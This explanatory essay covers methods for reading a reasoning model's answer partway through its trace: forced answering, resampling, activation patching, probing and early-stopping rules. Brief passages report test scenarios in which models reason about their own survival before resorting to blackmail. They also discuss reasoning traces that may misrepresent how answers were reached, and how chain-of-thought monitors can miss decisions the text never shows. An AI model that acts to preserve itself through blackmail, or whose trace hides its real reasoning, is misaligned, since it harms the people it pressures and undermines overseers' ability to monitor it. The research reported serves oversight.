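# What interventions reveal about a language model's current belief

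## What does it mean to ask what a model currently thinks?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Given a maths problem, it writes, often at length, as it sets the problem up, tries things and checks them, and then gives its final answer. Researchers call the working the chain of thought, or the trace.

A growing body of research interrupts a model's reasoning trace partway through to find out what the model thinks at that point. Some researchers cut the text off and make the model answer immediately. Others have it continue from the same point many times and count how often it reaches each answer. Still others replace some of the numbers the model is computing with. Papers often call the result the model's "belief" at that moment, but these procedures do different things and may disagree, even for the same model at the same point in the same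 problem.

### How a model writes a trace

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split differs between models; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). One run of the model takes in all the text so far and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. Generating a trace of four thousand tokens therefore takes four thousand runs, and each run uses only the text so far and the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training.

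The software draws each token at random, within limits the user sets. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always takes the most likely one. Researchers who study traces usually leave some randomness in. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used a temperature of 0.7 and drew only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability.

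So a model does not have one trace for a question. It has a probability distribution over a huge number of possible traces. If Q is the question and C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ are the tokens of a trace, the probability of that trace is a product with one factor for each draw:

p(C₁, …, Cₙ | Q) = p(C₁ | Q) × p(C₂ | Q, C₁) × … × p(Cₙ | Q, C₁, …, Cₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on every token before it, so a chance draw early on can change the rest of the text. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the question of who is the current British head of state. Partway through its reasoning, the model writes "The current year is", and the next token could be either 2021 or 2024. Drawing 2021 leads to the answer Queen Elizabeth, while drawing 2024 leads to King Charles. By its final words the model may look completely certain, because the earlier text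 has already determined the answer.

A prefix is the question plus the trace up to some chosen point. Two runs with the same prefix can end in different answers because the tokens sampled after it can differ.

### What goes on inside

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each adjust it. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. When a layer adjusts a vector, it can also use the vectors at earlier positions but not those at later ones, so adding text after a prefix doesn't change the prefix's activations.

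Information in a language model moves up the layers and forward along the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) points out that what the model works out in its late layers can reach its early layers only if the model writes it down as a token, which the next run takes as input. The paper therefore describes the chain of thought as a form of working memory, and argues that a problem with enough sequential steps forces the model to use it.

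The weights and the text together determine the model's activations. Suppose two continuations are sampled from the same prefix, and one ends in the right answer and the other in a wrong one. The activations at the prefix are the same in both cases, so whatever the model "already thinks" at that point can't show which one will succeed. That depends on tokens that haven't been sampled yet.

### One multiplication, four ways to ask

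Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 23. It first plans to split the product into 17 × 20 and 17 × 3, then computes 340 + 51 = 391, then checks the answer, perhaps by dividing 391 by 17. Longer reasoning traces contain the same kinds of steps. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) sorts the sentences of a trace into eight types, including plan generation, active computation and self-checking. In arithmetic, the researcher also knows every intermediate value, which is one reason *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studies multi-digit addition.

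If we stop the trace right after the plan, the model has written down how it will split the product but has not yet multiplied anything.

To force an answer, the researcher cuts the trace here, closes the thinking section, and adds an answer suffix such as "the final answer is". Whatever the model writes next is its forced answer, which it has to produce without a written 340 or 51 to work from. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) repeats this after every step of a trace, starting with no reasoning, and calls the resulting sequence of answers an answer trajectory.

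In **resampling**, the researcher adds nothing to the plan, has the model continue from it many times with fresh random draws, and records each final answer. Most continuations might add 340 and 51 to get 391, while a few write 17 × 3 as 41 and get 381. The continuation distribution is the share of continuations that end in each answer.

**Patching** means overwriting some activations with ones saved from a run on a different input and observing the effect on the output, as defined in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024). For example, a researcher could save an activation from a run on 17 × 24, where the plan reads 17 × 20 plus 17 × 4, and write it over the matching activation in the 17 × 23 run. The researcher then checks whether the model produces 68 and 408 instead of 51 and 391.

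**Probing.** A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations from many traces to predict the final answer. Applied to the activations at the end of the plan, it gives a probability for each possible answer without affecting the run. It needs a fixed list of answers, so the multiplication would have to be posed as a multiple-choice question, like those in *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026).

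A patch that changes the output shows that the activation was enough, in that setting, to carry the difference between the two problems. The result is harder to interpret when the output doesn't change. Lincroft and colleagues take it to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere. In the multiplication, it is in the question, where the model can still attend to the "23".

Macar and colleagues call an intervention on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the inserted text itself, given everything before it, and off-policy if it would not have. After the plan to split the product, "First, 17 × 20" is on-policy, while a handwritten "I have a feeling it is 400" is almost certainly off-policy. By their definition, a sentence that the same model wrote in another trace is also off-policy if it would not have come up in this one. The distinction is a matter of degree, since "plausibly"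 has no agreed threshold. Resampling stays on-policy because the model writes every word of the continuation. An answer suffix in the middle of a plan is usually off-policy, because a model that has just decided how to split a product would rarely announce its final answer next.

The other term is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two distributions P and Q over possible answers, it is

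KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × log [P(a) / Q(a)],

where the sum runs over every answer a to which P gives any probability. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Take a question with two possible answers, A and B. If P is certain of A and Q is evenly split, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. Swap P and Q and it becomes infinite, because the distribution that is certain of A gives B no chance at all. So the order matters, and anyone who estimates the two distributions from a limited number of samples has to decide what to do about answers that never turned up in one of them.

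Bogdan and colleagues measure how much a single sentence matters by drawing 100 forced answers just before it and 100 just after it, then computing the KL divergence between the two sets. They make a similar comparison with resampled continuations. KL divergence measures the size of the change but not its direction, so a sentence that corrects a wrong answer can score as high as one that causes it.

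### Three things "currently thinks" can mean

If someone points to the end of the plan and asks what the model thinks 17 × 23 is, they could be asking what it would answer if stopped now. Forced answering is a way to find out. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary published by the interpretability company Goodfire to accompany the paper by Boppana and colleagues, says the method shows what the model would answer "if made to answer right now".

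Asking what a model currently thinks can also mean asking where its reasoning is heading. This question is about the rest of the trace, and researchers address it by resampling. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) defines the probability of ending in answer a from a given prefix as a sum over every possible continuation. Each term is the probability of that continuation times the probability that the model answers a after writing it. There are too many terms to add up, so researchers estimate the sum by sampling.

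Or they could want to know what content inside the model is driving its output now. At the end of the plan, that content may have little to do with 391. It could be something like "multiply 17 by 20 next", with the product not yet represented anywhere. Patching is the method for this question because it changes part of the model's internal state and checks whether the output changes.

The answers to these questions can differ even when nothing has gone wrong. A model that cannot multiply two-digit numbers without writing out the steps might answer 381 if stopped after the plan, but reach 391 nearly every time if left to continue. Meanwhile, the plan drives its next words. These facts are consistent, and it would be odd to insist that one of them is what the model "really" thinks. A model that had memorised the product would give 391 in both cases, which would make the difference between the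 questions easy to miss.

Probes do not fit neatly under any of the three. A probe learns from final answers, so its output is best read as a forecast of the model's final answer. But it makes that forecast from activations, and it can pick up information there that the model never uses. Lincroft and colleagues therefore distinguish observation, which shows what a model represents, from intervention, which is needed to show what the model uses.

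Much of the literature uses "belief" for all of these readings. Whether the word fits any of them depends partly on what philosophers require of a belief, such as some stability across rewordings of a question.

### Why people want the reading

One reason is to judge whether the written reasoning reflects how the model made its decision. Developers commonly train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, and Korbak and colleagues note that this training does not directly supervise the reasoning trace. The trace only has to help the model reach a rewarded answer, so it may be incomplete or inaccurate. The model that memorised 17 × 23 might still write out the split, the two products and the check, leading a reader to conclude that the split produced the answer. Boppana and colleagues call this mismatch performative reasoning. The same doubt arises in a higher-stakes test scenario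 studied by Macar and colleagues, in which models write about their own survival before resorting to blackmail. The researchers want to know whether those sentences influence the choice.

Another reason to ask is monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes monitorability as a core pillar of the company's safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and says the company has so far relied on the chain of thought as well as on actions and activations. A monitor is often a second AI system that reads the trace and flags anything suspicious, so that a person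 or a program can block the action or look closer. Such a monitor has only the text to work with. If a decision forms before the text mentions it, or the text never mentions it, a reading from inside the model might give a warning that the trace does not. When an agent is about to send an email or delete a file, what is driving that action matters more than what the agent would say if interrupted.

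The third reason is money. Every token requires a run of the model, and a reasoning model can generate thousands of them for one answer, some of them after it has reached the answer it will give. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares ten methods for cutting traces short. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) examine a popular method that forces an answer at regular intervals and stops once the answers agree. They object that agreement shows only that an answer has persisted under repeated asking, not that the reasoning is finished. If the multiplying model gives 381 each time someone interrupts its planning, that shows only what it answers when interrupted, while the person paying for the tokens wants to know whether the next few lines would change the answer. A stopping rule of this kind is only as good as the model's current answer is at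 predicting the one its reasoning would reach.

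## What does a forced answer measure?

Forcing an answer means cutting a finished trace after some step i, then adding the marker that closes the thinking section, followed by an answer suffix. The steps are usually sentences. Each forced answer comes from a fresh copy of the saved text, so forcing an answer at step 5 has no effect on the answer at step 6.

The suffix depends on the kind of answer the researcher wants. For multiple-choice questions, *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* tells the model to answer in a fixed data format, then supplies that format up to the answer letter, so the next token should be A, B, C or D. For maths problems, the suffix opens the box that the final number goes in. For an agent's choice of tool, the suffix starts a tool call and stops just before the tool's name.

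Let R₁, …, Rᵢ be the first i steps of the trace, and let S be the closing marker together with the suffix. Then

Fᵢ(a) = p(a | Q, R₁, …, Rᵢ, S)

is the probability that the model answers a when forced at step i. If a takes several tokens, Fᵢ(a) is the product of their probabilities, as it was for a whole trace. F₀ is the distribution over answers with no reasoning, and Fₙ is the distribution after the complete trace.

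When the possible answers are a few letters, the researcher can read their probabilities directly from a single run. Some researchers instead sample many answers and count them, as Bogdan and colleagues do. Many studies keep only the most likely answer, which takes little compute but loses information. If Fᵢ(391) falls from 0.95 to 0.55 over one sentence, the most likely answer is still 391, so the drop goes unrecorded.

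The procedure goes back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues' *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Their model, a 175-billion-parameter assistant, typically reasoned in about four sentences. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, asked for the single most likely answer, and checked whether it matched the answer after the full reasoning. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. They took an unchanging answer as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which the model produces after the conclusion is settled.

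But how much the answers changed was a poor predictor of whether the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, answers changed more than on any other task except AQuA, yet reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%.

### Answer trajectories

Current reasoning models write far more than four sentences, so their answer trajectories are long enough to have a shape. If A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ are the forced answers, *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* defines the index of the last switch as

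t* = the largest i for which Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁.

From step t* + 1 onwards, nothing the model writes alters the forced answer. Suppose the trajectory in the multiplication is

381, 391, 381, 381, 381, 381, 391, 391, 391, 391,

where the first answer comes before any reasoning. There are three switches, and t* is 5, because A₅ is 381 and A₆ is 391. The brief 391 at step 1 is a transient flip: the answer changes, and within three steps the old one returns.

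The paper treats these flips as noise and removes them with a rule called hold-for-k smoothing, which accepts a new answer only after it has appeared k steps in a row. With k = 3, the example has just one switch, at step 8, when 391 appears for the third time in a row. If a model reaches its answer only in the last sentence or two of a trace, that answer can't appear three times in a row, so the smoothed trajectory shows no switch.

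*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* finds that on Qwen3-4B, an open four-billion-parameter model, the forced answer changes in only 32% of queries, and that an average of 760 tokens follow the last change. The 32% is an average over very different tasks. Before smoothing, the answer changes in 81% of the numeric maths problems, 47% of the search queries, 41% of the multiple-choice questions and 2% of the tool choices. A benchmark with more maths and fewer tool calls would have produced a much higher average.

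The 760-token figure matches the smoothed trajectories, where the four tasks average 756 tokens after the last switch; without smoothing, they average 549. The figure also seems to cover only traces that switch. By the paper's definition, every token in a trace that never switches counts as coming after the last switch. About 98% of Qwen3-4B's tool-selection traces never switch, so including them would make the average share of tokens after the last switch on that task at least about 98%, rather than 41%.

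Transient flips are common. The paper reports about three per trace on multiple-choice and numeric tasks, though its results by model range from about one to two on multiple choice and from three to six on numeric problems. On three harder benchmarks, the average is between 6.5 and 7.1. Some of these flips probably come from recording only the top answer. If Fᵢ stays split almost evenly between 381 and 391, a tiny shift is enough to swap them, which looks like a change of mind.

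The reasoning is still useful. Stopping Qwen3-4B before it reasons at all lowers its accuracy by about 15 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and 60 on the numeric ones. It is fair to say that the model decides its multiple-choice answers early, but not its numeric ones.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, track the model's confidence as well as its answer. They take pᵢ, the probability of the first token of the forced answer at step i, and compute the gain at each step:

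Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The commitment boundary is the step with the largest gain in confidence. Every trace has such a step by definition, even if confidence rises evenly throughout, so it is more useful to check whether that gain is much larger than the others.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b has a confidence at most steps that is close either to its level with no reasoning or to its level after the full trace. One sentence usually accounts for most of the increase. In the median trace, the largest gain is 4.6 times the second largest.

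The position of that sentence depends more on the model than on the task. Gemma-4-26B, a Google model, often reaches the boundary, where the forced answer settles, after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, while gpt-oss-20b reaches it after 43–68%.

Before the boundary, the model may be confident in an answer it later drops. Scalena and colleagues call these answers mid-guesses. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's traces are 688 tokens long when they contain a mid-guess and 306 when they don't. Separate traces of the same problem tend to produce the same mid-guesses, with a median overlap between two traces of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they are unlikely to be random noise. This overlap doesn't show that the model was considering those answers as it reasoned, because a model forced to answer the same question too early might make the same mistake each time.

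The text itself gives little indication of where the boundary falls. Sentences opening with words like "wait" and "but", which a reader would take as signs of doubt, are about as common after the boundary as before it, even though the forced answer has usually stopped changing by then.

To test the boundary, the researchers corrupted some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on problems from AIME 2025, a hard high-school competition. They shifted each of these numbers by 1 to 5, forced an answer again, and checked whether it matched the original. It did in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. At 50% corruption, the figures were 27% and 72%.

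The two conditions differ in more than the location of the damage, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that the later text hardly matters. In the "before" runs, the model had only the corrupted prefix, while in the "after" runs it had the whole trace, including an undamaged copy of everything up to the boundary, which was enough to produce the answer on its own. A closer comparison would corrupt the early numbers and leave the rest of the trace in place. The later text also clearly has some influence on a forced answer, because at 50% corruption the answer changed in 28% of the "after" runs even though the model still had the undamaged copy.

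### How much reasoning comes after the answer?

Lorup (2026) made the largest and coarsest of these measurements in *Concise-9B*, forcing an answer every 2,048 tokens in the traces of Qwen3.5-9B. He counts an answer as fixed from the first point where the forced answer and every later one match the trace's final answer. On 1,276 hard problems, 54% of the reasoning tokens came after that point, and on a broader set of 2,275 problems, 64% did. In half of all traces, the answer was fixed within the first 36% of the reasoning.

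Wrong answers also settle early. On both sets, in traces that ended with a wrong answer, 59% of the reasoning came after the answer was fixed. So a long stretch of agreement is little evidence that the answer is right.

Lorup then trained the model on the shortest of its own correct traces, plus a small share of answers that it wrote after reading several of its own attempts. The resulting model, Concise-9B, generates about two thirds as many tokens, with accuracy within one percentage point of the original across 8,983 problems. A smaller share of its reasoning comes after the fixed point (41% and 48%), and 86% of the reduction in reasoning comes from that part of the trace. This evidence is useful because it doesn't rest on forced answers alone. If the later reasoning had been essential, a model that skips much of it should have become noticeably worse. Concise-9B did do somewhat worse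 on the hard problems, solving 25 fewer of the 1,276 when both models could reason for up to 80,000 tokens.

The fixed point and the last switch can only be found in hindsight. Halfway through a trace, nobody knows whether the current answer of 391 will last. Lorup tried stopping Qwen3.5-9B as soon as three consecutive forced answers agreed, and accuracy fell by 9.2 points on the hard problems and 2.4 on the broader set. These losses support Mo, Zhao and Geng's objection to such rules, that agreement shows persistence rather than completion. Models often give the same provisional answer several times and then revise it.

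The spacing of the readings also affects the estimate. Lorup describes his estimate as conservative because an answer may have settled up to 2,048 tokens before the reading that first shows it. But the readings miss any flip that starts and ends between two of them. Researchers find many flips when they ask after every sentence, so more closely spaced readings might well put the fixed point later in some traces.

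Someone reading the trace would think the model settled on its answer later still. Lorup searched the text for explicit statements such as "the answer is", and looked for the first one after which all the statements agreed with the final answer. He found one before the end in only 30–61% of traces, depending on the model and problem set, and in those traces 5–11% of tokens came after it.

### Which traces get counted

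Scalena and colleagues keep only traces in which the reasoning helped. They drop a trace if the model answers correctly without reasoning, or if the full trace raises its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* applies no such filter.

If a model has memorised that 17 × 23 = 391, its forced answer is 391 at every step, including step 0. The filter removes this trace. Without the filter, it would count among the majority whose answer never changes and support the claim that models decide early. Qwen3-14B appears in both studies, and in the unfiltered one 55% of its multiple-choice traces never change their answer. The filter would remove all of these, because those that end with the right answer had it from the start, and those that end with a wrong answer never gained enough confidence in the right one.

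The filter also guarantees that confidence in the correct answer rises by at least 0.5 between the beginning and the end, so some of the distance between the two peaks is built in. The 4.6 ratio is still informative because the filter doesn't guarantee that the rise happens in one sentence. But the ratio describes traces in which the model needed its reasoning and got the answer right. We can't use it to estimate how often a model's reasoning crosses a sharp boundary in general, and it provides almost no information about wrong answers.

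Confidence comes from the first token of the answer, so two different answers that begin with the same token, such as 49 and 420, can be confused. Scalena and colleagues also discard traces where this happens. This removes 9% of traces on average but 57% for Gemma on AIME 2025, so the boundary position for that pairing is based on fewer than half of the traces.

One of the two main findings is about how often reasoning changes the forced answer, and the other is about how the change happens when reasoning corrects a wrong answer.

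### Work done while answering

Suppose we cut the multiplication right after the model has written 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 3 = 51. The forced answer is very likely 391, though the model has not yet written the sum. The model may have already added the two numbers by the end of the prefix, or it may add them only when the suffix prompts it to answer. Fᵢ(391) could be the same in both cases.

The suffix makes the second possibility real, because the model can use everything in the prefix at each suffix token. A ten-token suffix therefore adds ten positions at which the model can compute, all after the point the researcher wanted to examine. The suffix doesn't change the activations in the prefix, but the answer depends on both those activations and the computation over the suffix.

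This extra computation has a limit. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that supplying more text makes a model's computation wider but no deeper, because information still passes through the same fixed number of layers. Only tokens that the model writes itself make it deeper. The paper defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any fixed-depth computation can reach on it, and proves that a model without the content of its trace cannot exceed that ceiling. For some tasks where each step needs the previous step's result, the ceiling is no better than guessing.

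The proof concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it doesn't establish how much a particular model can do on a particular problem. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) also notes that writing the answer adds a little depth, since a model that writes 391 as three tokens runs three times.

In 2023, models that didn't write out their reasoning could work out little more than they could by answering at once. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots and saw no gain in accuracy. Later models do gain from such filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem but give the model more positions to compute at. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had Claude Opus 4.5 answer 907 fairly easy competition maths problems immediately. It got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt first listed the numbers from 1 to 300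 as filler.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, ran a similar test on 13 models with two kinds of arithmetic: expressions with five to seven nested operations, and products of two four-digit numbers. The filler was counting from 1 to 100. These are some of the results, as percentages of problems answered correctly with no written reasoning:

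| Model | Nested arithmetic | With filler | Four-digit multiplication | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | 16.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

17 × 23 would be trivial for several of these models, so if one answered 391 when forced to answer right after the plan, we couldn't tell whether the plan contained that answer. The table also shows that Qwen3.5-397B multiplies four-digit numbers almost perfectly but fails most of the nested expressions, so we can't predict how well it would do on one kind of problem from its strength on another.

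The makers of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 don't let outside users write the beginning of the model's reply, and the researchers warn that the figures for these models may reflect selection effects. Also, not every gain from filler comes from extra work on the problem. In one of their multiplication tests on another model, Qwen3-235B, the gain remained even when the filler positions had no access to the question.

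Models can also chain facts without writing them down. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tests this with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the questions that chained two facts and 34% of those that chained three. Without filler, the score on three-fact questions was 18%, according to Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) in *Reading Between the Dots*.

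Brauer and colleagues also looked at where DeepSeek V3 works out the intermediate steps of a problem. They gave it small systems of equations that took several steps to solve, and used a technique called the logit lens, which translates the activations at each layer into their most likely tokens. With no filler, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position, the early ones in earlier layers and the final answer in later ones, so the model was going through the steps at the moment it had to answer. With 25 dots before the answer, the same steps were spread over the dots. Filler raised accuracy on these problems from 31% to as much as 61%. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it.

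That is direct evidence that a model can compute an answer on the spot, and the last result suggests that written reasoning often works the same way, with the model computing each value when it has to write it. The logit lens can miss information that activations hold in another form, so it doesn't rule out that relevant information was present earlier. These experiments also start from the bare question, while a forced answer in the middle of a trace starts from a partly solved problem, which should leave less to compute.

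The results differ for smaller models on harder problems. He et al. erased the traces of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on MATH-500 and AIME problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. When they kept part of the trace, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. In these cases, a correct forced answer is good evidence that the earlier reasoning produced it, because the model had little chance of working it out during the suffix.

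Fᵢ measures whether the model can get from the prefix to an answer with a small amount of further computation. How much this tells us about the prefix depends on how much the model can do with that computation. The jump at the commitment boundary may mark the step at which the model settles on an answer, or the step at which the remaining work becomes small enough to finish during the suffix. In the multiplication, writing down 340 and 51 could produce such a jump before the model has added them. On the second reading, a model that is better at computing without writing would reach its boundary earlier even if it settled on an answer no sooner, which could account for some of the difference between Gemma and gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They describe the suffix as "a soft intervention" that pushes the model to commit when it might have gone on deliberating,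 and they limit their conclusions to the answer it would give if forced.

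## Did the model hold the answer before it was asked?

A model that gives 391 as a forced answer may have produced the number only because the suffix called for one. Such an answer can look convincing, as a guessing game shows. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) showed two open models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked which option they had chosen, the models gave answers that ranged across all ten.

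These answers can't have reflected an earlier choice, because every run had the same text, and therefore the same activations, up to "DONE". Shkolnikov uses "deferred commitment" to mean the mistake of treating such an answer as evidence of an earlier choice. He then told the models in the prompt that their secret option was number 8. They put about 99.9% of their probability on that option and almost never changed their answer when he asked again. Without a written choice, their answers changed when he repeated the question. Luo and colleagues had seen this pattern in an earlier experiment and interpreted it as a drifting belief.

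The argument from identical activations doesn't apply to reasoning traces, because each trace is a different text and may contain work that points to one answer. But the game suggests that a model holding an answer will give it almost every time, no matter when the researcher asks. That standard is easy to meet, though, because the models could read the answer in the prompt.

### Two wordings for the same prefix

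Mo and colleagues ran a similar check on reasoning traces. They had two open models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, write traces for three sets of competition maths problems. They then made the models answer at regular points in the saved text, as often as every 64 tokens, with each answer limited to 32 tokens. Because the text was fixed, they could ask for the answer in different wordings after exactly the same reasoning.

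They used two suffixes at each point, one of their own and one from CertaIndex, a published early-stopping method. The two suffixes produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. They were about equally accurate, differing by 0.9 percentage points over 46,360 positions.

Mo and colleagues argue that a model with a settled but mistaken belief would give the same wrong answer to both suffixes. They conclude that the suffix forces an early answer from unfinished reasoning rather than revealing something the model already holds.

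In a smaller set of traces by the DeepSeek model, two annotators independently labelled all 134 cases in which successive forced answers agreed on a wrong value. In 56.7% of them, the model had not converged on any answer, and the forced answer was a guess, a placeholder or an intermediate quantity. Another 18.7% were artifacts of the answer format. The model had settled on a wrong value in only 24.6%.

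On one problem, which asks for the cosine of an angle, the model's forced answer was 0 for the first 27 queries, up to token 1,728 of a 3,683-token trace. The model later reached the correct answer, −24/25, and finished with it. Another problem asks what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches. For more than two thirds of that trace, the forced answer was the letter D. The question has no lettered options, so D seems unlikely to be a belief about the fraction.

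The percentages come from one model with a limit of 3,072 tokens per trace. Mo and colleagues also used a stopping rule that required little agreement, which catches more unconverged answers. They describe this part of the work as diagnostic. The labels cover only wrong answers, so they don't measure how often a correct early answer is a lucky placeholder.

### Agreement doesn't mean the reasoning has finished

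An answer that stays the same for 27 queries would satisfy most definitions of stability. Mo and colleagues measured the negative effects of the difference between a persistent answer and finished reasoning, which they call the consensus–termination gap.

In nearly all of 1,500 traces of MATH-500 problems, there was a point at which three consecutive forced answers agreed and contained no hedging word such as "wait". At the first such point, the agreed answer was right 50.5% of the time, while the full traces ended with the right answer 90.7% of the time. In 736 traces, the model gave the same answer three times in a row and later dropped it, and 84.2% of those traces still ended with the right answer.

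According to the paper, agreement among forced answers tracks correctness once a trace is over, but part of the evidence is weak. When the last five forced answers agreed, the final answer was right 90.4% of the time, no better than the average for all traces.

Agreement is useful when a model solves a problem several times from scratch and the majority answer is chosen, because an error in one attempt need not appear in the others. But successive forced answers on one trace share nearly all their text, so if the model wrote 17 × 3 = 41 near the start, the mistake carries over to every later query.

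A stricter rule stops the model only after twelve matching answers in a row, taken 128 tokens apart. This rule still saved 32% of the tokens, but 216 of its 2,045 stops (about 11%) committed to an answer that the model would have abandoned had it continued. In 155 of these cases, the model would have corrected a wrong answer. In 45 it would have changed one wrong answer to another, and in 16 it would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

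The imbalance between 155 and 16 arises partly because, as Mo and colleagues acknowledge, these models usually end up right, so there are many more corrections to lose by stopping early than right answers to save. Stopping early still lost those 155 corrections. Requiring 24 matching answers lowered the share of abandoned answers only to 7.0%, and the saving fell to 13%.

For comparison, they tested DEER, an early-stopping method by Yang and colleagues. At a boundary between stretches of reasoning, DEER has the model give a trial answer and stops the reasoning if the model's confidence in that answer passes a threshold. At a saving of 28%, DEER lowered accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, while the agreement rule with the smallest loss lowered it by 6.0.

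DEER differs from the agreement rules in where it prompts the model for an answer and in what signal it uses, so Mo and colleagues varied the two separately. The table gives the smallest change in accuracy, in percentage points, at which each combination could save 10% or 20% of the tokens.

| What decides the stop | Where the model answers | Saving 10% | Saving 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Mo and colleagues' positions | −2.7 | −6.2 |
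| Agreement | Reasoning boundaries | −3.8 | −10.2 |
| Confidence | Mo and colleagues' positions | +0.7 | −3.1 |
| Confidence | Reasoning boundaries | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Using confidence instead of agreement reduces the loss in every comparison, while moving the agreement rule to reasoning boundaries increases it. DEER also relies on forced answers, so these results don't justify dismissing forced answers altogether. The results suggest that much of the useful information is in the answer's probability. An agreement rule treats an answer of 0 given with a probability of 0.3 at every query the same as an answer of 391 given with a probability of 0.99.

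### A divided model would also change its answer

The same loss of information weakens the argument from wording, because a count of disagreements records whether the most likely answer changed but not how much the probabilities changed. Suppose that at the end of the multiplication plan, the model gives 391 a probability of 0.52 and 381 a probability of 0.48 with one suffix, and the reverse with the other. The most likely answer changes, but the KL divergence between the two distributions is only 0.003. If the probability of 391 were 0.95 with the first suffix and 0.05 with the second, with the rest on 381, the count would be the same but the divergence would be about 2.65.

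In the first case, the model was split almost evenly between two answers, and this split appeared with both suffixes, so it would be wrong to say that the model held nothing.

Random sampling adds to the problem. If a suffix draws its answers from a distribution F, two draws with that same suffix differ with probability

1 − Σ F(a)²,

where the sum runs over all answers. For an even split between two answers this is 50%, and for an even split among three it is 67%. A disagreement rate of 54% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often each suffix would disagree with itself, and Mo and colleagues report no such baseline.

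There is evidence that models start with a spread of candidate answers on some questions. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that on 67% of forecasting test questions, the forced answer matched the most common answer after free reasoning. On about two thirds of questions, reasoning mainly concentrated probability on the candidate already leading. To judge whether 67% is high, we would need to know how often two free runs match each other. Forecasting also depends heavily on what the model already knows, whereas the model may not hold the product of 17 × 23 in any form until it computes it.

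A better test would compare whole distributions. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide a template in *Mapping from Meaning*, although they reworded questions rather than answer suffixes. They asked a model the same trivia question in several ways, for example "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?", and separated the variation in its answers within each wording from the variation between wordings. They measured variation with numerical representations of meaning, because free-text answers can be similar without being identical. The older, entropy-based version is enough for answers that are numbers or option letters.

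Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is: H(G) = −Σ G(a) log G(a). Let G₁, …, Gₘ be the distributions of forced answers that m different suffixes produce at one prefix, and let Ḡ be their average. Then

H(Ḡ) = (1/m) Σ H(Gⱼ) + (1/m) Σ KL(Gⱼ ‖ Ḡ).

The first term on the right is the average spread within a wording, and the second is the spread from changing the wording. Dividing the second by the total gives a ratio much like the one Cox and colleagues use for prompt sensitivity. Wording accounts for about 0.1% of the total in the near tie above and about 71% in the case where 0.95 becomes 0.05.

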